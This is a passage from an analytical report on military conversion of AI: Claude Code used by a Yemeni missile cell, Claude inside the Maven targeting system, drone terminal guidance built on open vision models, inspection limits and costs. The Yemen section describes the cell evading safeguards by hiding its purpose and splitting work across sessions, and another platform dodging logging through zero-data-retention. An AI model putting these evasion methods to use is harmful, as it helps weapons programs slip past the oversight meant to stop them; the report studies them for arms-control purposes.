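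*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports further evidence from an anonymous American official, who estimated that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's chat platform, GenAI.mil, offered strong commercial models, but the official could not build agents on it, connect other programs to it or use it inside an email inbox. The estimate is one person's guess, and the models differed as well as the software. Access may also have varied between users, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July.

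Better base models also improve the systems already built around them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models from a year earlier were worse at optimizing drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Klein did not separate progress in the models from progress in the tools around them. Still, an army that already has working tools around a model can benefit from civilian progress by replacing the model with a newer one, without training anything itself.

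### A missile program that used Claude Code as its software staff

In September 2026 Anthropic described a cell in northern Yemen that was running three weapons programs: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a commercial scaffold that lets the model edit files, run programs and react to the results. Claude Code took the place of human software engineers in developing the software that steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight.

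The cell ran several instances of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. The cell's members assigned the work. They hid what the software was for and split the job across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through.

The cell also test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, its members asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong, so the test appears to have failed.

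Anthropic found the cell while investigating suspected weapons development, but does not explain what first drew its attention. It banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software, so the ban could not undo all the help the cell had already received.

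Anthropic does not name any organization or say how large the cell was, and it acknowledges that it saw only part of the overall program. It has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It has not said whether software caused the failed test, how far the two larger missile projects had progressed, or how long the same work would have taken without Claude.

In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted more cases like this one because AI spreads expertise and capability to more people. That is plausible for programming, but Anthropic notes that the groups in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware they were writing software for, and expertise with it. The Yemen cell apparently lacked programmers, or wanted to save their time, but it already knew about rockets.

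The case is awkward for treaty drafters because Claude was never part of the rocket. The description of autonomous weapons that government experts agreed in September 2026 refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". Even a broad reading of that phrase would probably not cover a model that writes guidance software but plays no part in the flight, because such a model is closer to a design office than to a component.

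### Commercial models inside Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which Palantir took over after Google withdrew in 2018. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven puts drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts had previously spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

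Much of the targeting work happens outside the language model. Image-recognition models search video and satellite pictures for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box. A human analyst checks the label. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

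Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), adds the language model to Maven. With AIP, Maven's users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with their own information and tools, and build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Another tool helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. These are the same layers as in the brigade example, with the strike tool included.

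The model in Maven was at first Claude, which Palantir had arranged to bring onto classified networks in November 2024. Accounts of its role in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, conflict. The Decoder, summarizing the Washington Post, reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials also credited Maven with identifying priority targets and helping to choose weapons. But *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that made Maven easier to operate and did not recommend targets directly. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage predate large language models.

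These accounts are easier to reconcile if "the system" means Maven as a whole. There is strong evidence that Maven proposes targets, but only weak evidence that Claude chose them. However, a model that drafts courses of action from thousands of detections can influence the choice without producing a list of coordinates.

A system's data can matter more than its model. During the campaign a missile killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change, and the school became a target, an error that inspecting Claude's weights would not have revealed.

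Claims about Maven's speed also concern the whole system:

- In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Most or all of that gain came before Claude joined the platform.
- An anonymous NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. If the two multiply, the total is fiftyfold.
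- Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). With 40-hour weeks, that is a thousandfold saving in labour.

The figures measure different things, and the largest comes from the vendor. Only the NGA official estimates how much language models alone contributed, and the basis for that estimate is not public.

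### Replacing the model and keeping the platform

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude, the model inside Maven, while the platform stayed in service. The government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Replacing it looked difficult at first. Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Claude Code, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that classified systems took a lot of work to integrate with and that he could not simply turn on other models, according to CSIS.

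According to Vincent, Michael was telling reporters by 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. In October Sankar said that the change had not affected operations and that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

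Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Scientific American points out that experienced users learn a model's particular faults, and may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Even so, the platform kept growing. A Marine Corps colonel said in March that the service would use Maven without Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*), and in October the Marines opened Maven to all their commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

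The replacement of Claude shows that Maven's military capability lay in its map, data feeds and strike tools. If a treaty had prohibited Claude as a military model in February, Maven would have been compliant again within months, with all three unchanged.

### What an inspector would have to examine

An agreement could let states keep the civilian models they declare but prohibit altered versions. To check compliance, an inspector could compare a hash of a model's weights with the hash of the declared copy. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. This would be a reasonable test for the fine-tuning that produced Salute-LLM, but the Yemen cell would pass because it used Anthropic's model as Anthropic served it.

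Maven would probably pass too. Vincent describes some of the Pentagon's commercial models as tuned for government, so their weights may differ from the public versions. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven's targeting functions depend on such tuning, and a state could also declare the tuned version.

To detect the conversion, inspectors would have to examine the whole system or its use. They would need the instructions, the document collection, the list of tools and permissions, the data connections and a sample of what users had asked. For Maven, that would expose much of what American intelligence collects and how. Few states would agree to such inspections, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified.

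A scaffold is also easy to change before inspectors arrive. Anthropic watched a China-based user build software for planning attacks on air defenses and, midway through the project, change the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The user could presumably have changed it back just as easily. Connections to live sensors and weapons are harder to hide or remove, so inspectors might learn more from examining those connections than from examining the model.

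### Logs, and where they stop

Inspectors might be able to rely on the company that hosts the model, which can keep a record of every request. The Yemen case is good evidence for this. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover such work from recovered hardware and public sources, but in this case Anthropic could read the requests.

However, hosted models do not always leave a useful record. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian buyer's price requests, tender documents and supplier searches each looked mundane, but together formed a scheme to get around European trade controls. A platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude hid its content through a zero-data-retention service, which does not store what users send. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator regained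 access within days of a ban.

The developer may not be the host, either. *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* (Poulson) reports that in October 2023 a Microsoft employee pitched OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sells through its own cloud, to the US military for surveillance and for training battle management systems. OpenAI said that it had not been involved and had no evidence of its models being used for surveillance in that way. In Maven, similarly, Palantir's software ran on Amazon's cloud with Anthropic's model inside, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon presumably controls any logs from Maven's classified networks, so a foreign inspector would have to ask the inspected state for them.

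No one outside the owner's organization has a record of how a downloaded model is used. The owner runs it on private machines and can switch off logging, delete the logs or show inspectors an edited set. Stricter monitoring of hosted models would also give a careful military team another reason to use a downloaded model, if the team had the hardware and could accept any loss in quality. The user who built the Taiwan scenario already had both kinds of model connected to the same targeting software, with Claude on Anthropic's servers and another model on an internal network. Anthropic could investigate the conversations with Claude, but it had no logs from the other model.

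## Drone guidance built from open-source vision models

The vision models that guide attack drones run on computers about the size of a bar of soap, whereas a language model on a private network needs a server. Many of these vision models began as free software that anyone could download. This kind of conversion has probably been used in combat more than any other, and it depends the least on the large models that most proposed AI rules address.

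### What a vision model does in a drone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, explains why the end of the flight is difficult. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the link. Even when the link holds, the video can arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 60 km/h covers 30 to 50 metres in that time.

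Vision software lets a drone recognise, track and steer toward a target in the last part of its flight without outside signals, so a jammer near the target no longer stops the attack. Recognition means finding objects in the camera image and labelling them, for example as a truck or a tank. Tracking means finding the same object in each new frame, even as it moves and appears larger during the approach. Steering means turning the object's position in the image into flight commands. If the truck slides toward the left edge, for example, the drone turns left.

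A useful guidance system can leave target recognition to the pilot. The Fourth Law, a company from Kyiv, showed CSIS a video feed in which the pilot spotted a moving truck and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck, another handled the flight, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. Russia's cheap Molniya drone uses simpler guidance. According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, it follows a moving patch that contrasts with its surroundings, without classifying what the patch is.

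### Following a target and choosing one

With Ukraine's guided drones of early 2025, the pilot selected the target and the software flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres, as Bondar explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. A person therefore chose the specific object to attack, such as a particular truck. If a drone instead flies to an area and its software decides which object there to hit, people have chosen only the area and the types of target.

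A drone that can recognise trucks and steer toward one already has most of the technology it needs to choose its own targets, but mistakes are much more serious when it does. When a drone loses a truck that its pilot told it to follow, the army has usually just wasted a drone. Software that chooses its own targets could mistake a bus for an army truck and attack the passengers, and there may be no pilot with a working link to stop it. An inspector might find the same camera and computer in both kinds of drone and have to read the software to tell them apart.

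### How far to trust the CSIS hit rates

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from Bondar's CSIS study of Ukraine. According to the study, terminal guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and one or two drones could do work that had taken eight or nine. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and reports that several interviewees from different organizations agreed on the hit rates. The study describes no trial, sample or count of flights. A success seems to mean a hit within what operators call a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

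The numbers of drones per target, "eight or nine" and "one or two", are roughly what the hit rates imply, so they are not independent evidence for those rates. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. That is five to ten drones at a hit rate of 10 to 20 percent, and fewer than one and a half at 70 to 80 percent.

The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those pilots achieve, less than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. Much of the benefit may be that a beginner can do an expert's job. Soldiers learn the autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day, so the software reduces the skill an army needs as well as the number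 of drones.

It is also unclear from the study whether the interviewees' figure of 70 to 80 percent takes into account drones that the enemy jammed or shot down before the pilot could lock on to a target. The guidance never starts on those flights, and leaving them out would raise the figure considerably. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to quote a high figure, too. A large improvement is believable because the software removes a well-known cause of failure, but the exact percentages are practitioners' estimates.

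Breaking Defense attributes to Bondar the claim that "most" of the guidance algorithms derive from free, public models, but the study itself says only that Ukrainian engineers "increasingly" use open-source tools and existing vision models. Developers then retrain the models on images from the war, often for one sector of the front, one type of drone or even one camera, because a tank seen from a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft looks different from one seen from an FPV drone just above the trees. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the Ukrainians had first wanted a single huge platform but found that small models were cheaper and easier to update.

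### The skeptical account

Three months after the CSIS study, a much more skeptical assessment came from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that follows the war closely. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. The software could do narrow tasks such as holding a lock on a target or navigating without GPS. A person generally still had to identify the target, and developers had to modify or retrain the software for new or complex surroundings.

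In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and performed "mediocrely" on front-line drones. It worked better on fixed-wing aircraft that flew longer distances, but small quadcopters had trouble getting within range and following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

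CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at one kilometre. The two accounts may describe different products, but the gap between them suggests that good systems achieved the 70 to 80 percent hit rate in favourable conditions, and that an average unit could expect a lower one.

While machine vision matured, Russia and Ukraine also countered jamming with fiber-optic drones, which need no AI. Each drone trails a thin cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, so vision software remained attractive for cheap drones that had to fly far.

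### Prices and numbers by late 2026

The institute's point about scale is now its most outdated. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million it produced that year, although Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of their 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is too high. If half of a fleet becomes four times as effective and the rest stays the same, the whole fleet becomes only 2.5 times as effective.

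On 1 December 2026 The Fourth Law announced a merger with Odd Systems, another Kyiv company, which makes drone cameras. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that their products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers, and that over 70 Ukrainian units use their autonomy systems. These are company figures, and the drone total includes ordinary cameras as well as guidance modules. The number of drones that can finish an attack alone could therefore be much smaller, though it is still likely to be far above the 10,000 of 2024. The companies said they merged because demand exceeded what they could make.

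The Ukrainian state also buys such drones regularly. In July 2026 it codified (formally registered for military supply) an FPV drone from TAF Industries with The Fourth Law's module, which can complete an attack after the pilot loses the link (24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*). A reporter who visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months describes drones with autonomous functions as routine in the war (AI Incident Database).

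Drones at very different prices now have terminal guidance. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a Ukrainian drone that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* reports that Russia has put the machine vision from its long-range Geran drone on the Gerbera, a foam-and-plywood aircraft it first used as a decoy.

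| System | Side | Reported price | What the vision software does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law's module | Ukraine | $50 to $100, without the drone | Follows a target that the pilot marks | CSIS |
| Vyriy 15 | Ukraine | About $500 | Terminal guidance | Amir |
| Molniya | Russia | About $300 at first; about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link | Follows a target that the operator marks; some test versions choose one | Bondar |
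| Gerbera | Russia | About $10,000 before the upgrade | Follows a target marked from about a kilometre away | Euromaidan Press |
| Lancet | Russia | About $50,000 | Terminal guidance, though outsiders dispute how much it does alone | Bondar |
| Geran | Russia | $50,000 to $100,000 | Same as the Gerbera | Euromaidan Press |

The guidance is a small part of these prices. The cost of the software is unknown, but the computer that runs it on the Gerbera costs tens of dollars, so an army can put guidance on drones it expects to lose. Ukraine launches hundreds of mid-range strike drones a day, many with AI targeting, and its defense ministry hopes to buy 100,000 of them for 2027.

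### Russia's use of civilian software

Russia has taken a similar approach. Bondar (2026) finds that Russian developers generally adapt foreign open models, including for drones, instead of training large ones of their own. The V2U, an attack drone that Russia has used since at least 2025, reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a public object-detection model from 2020.

The Lancet's software may have come from a civilian product. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, also sells drones that use onboard software called IRRA to inspect pipelines and look for wildfires and floods. In an interview, a Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last stage of an attack. Bondar infers that the two are the same software. The similar names are suggestive, but she has no technical proof, and Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one Lancet strike on a naval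 drone thought a human was steering the Lancet to the end.

The Molniya shows how little an organization needs to start building drones. Volunteers and civilian engineers designed it in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after it proved effective in combat. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version, compared with 400 Lancets. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya now have basic AI functions. Kronshtadt, a large drone company that depended on state contracts, had promised sophisticated swarms since 2021. Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

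### From following to choosing

Most drones still depend on their operators, as the institute claimed. But in June 2025 it had already noted reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that selected targets without an operator's approval. The V2U fits this description. Those that Ukraine intercepted in the summer of 2025 carried modems for mobile networks, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them or called them off.

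On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators found that it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code for the kinds of object it would attack. They concluded that an operator had sent it to the gas station and left the software to pick the exact target there, probably the propane tanks.

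The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). A navigation failure therefore caused the deaths, although the software was there to choose a target. All the technical evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, and the two wrecks they showed reporters were from other drones. Even so, readable targeting code is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack one.

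Ukraine is working on the same capability. Its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. In 2025 Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, described three Ukrainian drones that coordinated the timing of a strike without a pilot intervening. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. If the report is true, such weapons had killed people a year before the institute published its assessment, though only in a test.

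Experts still disagree about whether any of this amounts to full autonomy. Bondar wrote in April 2026 that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. Around the same time, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded the opposite after more than a dozen interviews. The dispute is partly about standards. The developers interviewed for it were asking whether a drone could search, identify and attack reliably at scale. The Zaporizhzhia strike gives no reason to think so, but it does indicate that an army may use such a drone before it is reliable.

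The models still need retraining. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Snow can cause errors in a model trained on too few snowy images. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bombers in 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tires on them so that they would match stored images less well. Developers need new images to counter each such disguise, but retraining a small model is faster and cheaper than building a new weapon.

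### Why limits on large models miss this case

Several proposals for governing AI start from the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Drone companies keep their own training runs private, but anyone can estimate the computation behind YOLOv5 from public figures. The largest standard version needs about 206 billion operations to process one image. Its developers trained it on about 118,000 images and went through the whole set 300 times. Learning from an image takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it, so the total is:

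3 × 206 billion × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than 1/450,000 of the European threshold and about a tenth of the computation the SALUTE team used to fine-tune its doctrine assistant. At the same chip speed and rental price, training the vision model from scratch would cost about $150. Vision training may use the chips less efficiently, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only $1,500. The V2U could well run a smaller version that took even less computation to train. A threshold low enough to cover these models would also cover many student projects.

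Controls on release would come too late, because YOLOv5 has been public since 2020 and copies are all over the world. Farmers use models of this kind to count fruit and livestock, cities use them to measure traffic, and security companies use them to spot intruders. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes, later adapted it for military use, and has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance. A ban on software that recognises vehicles from the air would stop traffic surveys as well as attacks, and it would not cover the basic Molniya, whose guidance does not recognise vehicles.

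An inspector would learn little from comparing a drone's model with its public original, because a farmer who retrains the same model on pictures of apples also changes the weights. The inspector would need to know what the model had learned to find, which encryption can hide. Ukrainian companies encrypt their guidance software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read Russian targeting code only because it was unencrypted.

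### What outsiders can still see

The aircraft are the easiest part to observe, especially after they crash. Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of components from Russian weapons, and investigators have linked the same model of Nvidia computer to four families of Russian drones and missiles. One of these computers, made in March 2025, was in a cruise missile that the agency added to its database in August 2026. Bondar found that American firms had supplied 57 percent of the processors among 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets. Recovered parts help investigators find where components leak from the supply chain, but rarely show whether a drone followed a target or chose one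 itself.

Factories are visible once production is large. Gerbera kits arrive from China for assembly at Russia's Alabuga plant. The Fourth Law is setting up thermal-sensor production in Europe and the United States because it depends on Chinese components to a degree it calls "critical". The company eventually wants to make millions of sensors a year, partly for cars and robots, so even a sensor factory will have civilian customers. Observers would probably have missed the Molniya while volunteers were building it in garages. An agreement that relied on watching factories could limit mass production, but would probably not prevent a state from developing a design and keeping it ready.

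Testing is harder to hide than training, because a drone has to fly. Russia began testing its self-targeting Molniyas in May 2026 by attacking Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainian air defenders could study every wave. A country at peace would use a closed range, but it would still need realistic targets and strong jamming. When the American company Shield AI demonstrated a reconnaissance drone in Ukraine in 2024, seven powerful jammers ran at once. Jammers are radio transmitters, so other states may be able to detect such a test from a distance, though they could not tell what software the drone was running.

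Battlefield data is the least visible of these signs, but access to it can leave records. Ukraine's defense ministry has a large collection of images from the war, which volunteers helped to label. Approved companies train their models on government computers and take away only the finished software, so the ministry can know who used which data. An inspector would need Ukraine's cooperation to find this out. Companies can also build a basic product without such data. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, trained its software on open-source data, and the software can reportedly recognise infantry, civilian cars, artillery and tanks and lock on to them from a kilometre away.

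## The costs of military data, system integration and testing

Training a drone's vision model from scratch costs roughly $150, and the 166 GPU-hours used for the SALUTE doctrine assistant cost about $1,580. Armed forces that use AI in combat still spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it, because training is a small part of what they pay for. If conversion is expensive, it is because they also need labeled military data, a program of tests, people who can use the result, and connections to sensors, weapons and secret networks.

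### Labeled military data

An image-recognition model learns from pictures that people have labeled, for example by drawing a box around each vehicle in a satellite photograph and recording what it is. Almost anyone can label cars on a street, but telling one missile launcher from another in a radar image takes training, and the labeler may need a security clearance to see the image.

The best public figure for the cost of labeling military data comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the image-recognition side of Maven. NGA (2024) asked companies to bid for Sequoia, a contract worth up to $708 million over up to seven years, to label data that helps Maven's models detect, track and classify objects. Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company, won it in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling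 contract* (2025). Agency officials called it the US government's largest AI labeling project to date, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

The $708 million is a ceiling, equal to about $101 million a year if spread evenly, and the agency may order much less. The contract also serves several programs across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and some of the work involves text. The figure is therefore what a superpower is prepared to pay to keep many models accurate for years, and converting a single model would cost far less.

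Language models need much less human labeling, because other models can write their training examples, as they did for SALUTE and EdgeRunner. Expert time then becomes a testing cost. FitzGerald and colleagues grade their test sets by how much experts contribute. Experts write every question and answer in a gold set, check machine-assisted material in a silver set, and have no part in a bronze set. Gold sets are "substantially more expensive", though the company gives no price. Only the 142-question cyber test is gold. The company does not publish its bronze results, because no expert has confirmed that the questions reflect what soldiers need.

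### Sensors, vehicles and secret networks

The US Army's TITAN is a vehicle-mounted ground station that uses AI to recommend targets for long-range weapons, based on data from ground sensors, drones, aircraft and satellites. According to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026), the Army ordered eight stations for $192 million, or $24 million each. In 2024 it agreed to pay Palantir $178.4 million for ten prototypes, about $18 million each. One production station costs as much as 15,000 training runs like SALUTE's.

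That comparison exaggerates the cost of the AI, since a ground station would need power, cooling and protection from the weather even without AI. The defense company Anduril receives $65 million of the $192 million for hardware and for fitting the equipment into its shelters. Palantir and its partners receive the other $127 million, and the Army has not said how much of that pays for software.

Maven Smart System is mostly software, but it has to reach a whole military. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times its original budget (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*, Brennan Center for Justice). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At 100,000 users, the planned spending comes to about $13,000 per person. The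 Pentagon recovers some of this cost because Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Secrecy also raises costs. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers and that secure computing power is "very expensive". He wants Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-run data centers. The added expense probably matters little for a job as small as SALUTE's, but more for a large model trained on years of classified imagery.

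Even well-funded military AI projects can fail to produce a working system. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine AI with augmented reality, which overlays information on a soldier's view. Toh and Ayoub report that the partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army has since passed the contract to Anduril.

### Testing, and the people who use the result

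The TITAN contracts do not list a separate price for testing. The closest figure is the $178.4 million for the prototypes, which also covers their design and construction. As part of testing, soldiers used the prototypes for four years before the Army ordered production, and the Army tried the system again in August 2026 in a large exercise in the Mojave Desert.

Testing a whole system can reveal faults that a model's benchmark scores cannot. American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming, according to Toh and Ayoub.

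After the Mojave exercise, reporters asked Colonel Jonathan Lipscomb, who manages the TITAN project, what still needed improvement. He answered vaguely but mentioned tactics and the need to change the Army's culture so that units accept what the technology gives them. A TITAN analyst has to approve or reject each recommended target, and so must be able to tell when a recommendation rests on bad data. Nobody has published what it costs to train such people. Maven's 100,000 users give some idea of how many an army might need.

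The Pentagon also pays for the AI companies' own staff. In July 2025 it signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four contracts set up a two-way exchange of information. A researcher who studied them described company engineers working "in lockstep" with the department.

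| Item | Doctrine assistant | Fielded targeting system |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | About $1,580 for the final SALUTE run | Not public |
| Data | 255,000 machine-written examples; cost not public | Up to $708 million over seven years, shared by many programs (NGA) |
| System integration | Little for a laptop; cost on secret networks not public | $24 million per TITAN station, including hardware (DefenseScoop); nearly $1.3 billion for Maven through 2029 (Toh and Ayoub) |
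| Testing | Five practitioners audited 400 questions; cost not public | Four years of trials with TITAN prototypes; no separate price (DefenseScoop) |
| People | Eight authors | More than 100,000 Maven users; training cost not public (Harper) |

*The training cost is an estimate from chip rental prices in late November 2026. The other dollar figures are contract values or planned spending, and they overlap, so adding them up would give a meaningless total.*

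### Goldfarb and Lindsay on data and judgment

Two terms from economics, prediction and judgment, help to explain this pattern. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) argues that AI makes people more important in war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) had already set out the reasoning.

A decision, in their account, has four parts. Someone collects data, uses it to fill in missing information (prediction), decides which outcomes matter and how much (judgment), and then acts. Machine learning makes prediction easier. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as when a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. Easier prediction similarly raises the value of data and judgment. Both are scarce in war because enemies hide and lie, and commanders disagree about what a target is worth.

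Whether a machine can take over a task therefore depends on two conditions.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting errors: automation is risky |
| **Difficult judgment** | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

Commercial experience fits the theory fairly well. In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay note that companies such as Amazon and FedEx gained from AI because they had invested in data and deliberately chosen what to predict. After ChatGPT appeared, Lindsay (2023) argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI relies on institutional conditions that war may not provide.

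Foundation models weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that data is scarce. Pre-training now lets one enormous investment in data serve thousands of tasks, including answering questions about doctrine, whereas in 2020 it was natural to assume that each new task would need its own large collection of examples. Data is still scarce for targeting, which depends on live data and on classified sensors whose images rarely resemble public photographs.

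Language models can also support judgment by drafting several plans and listing the risks of each. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" more narrowly, to mean deciding what to value. A model can rank a bridge as more valuable than a depot, but a commander still has to decide whether to accept that ranking.

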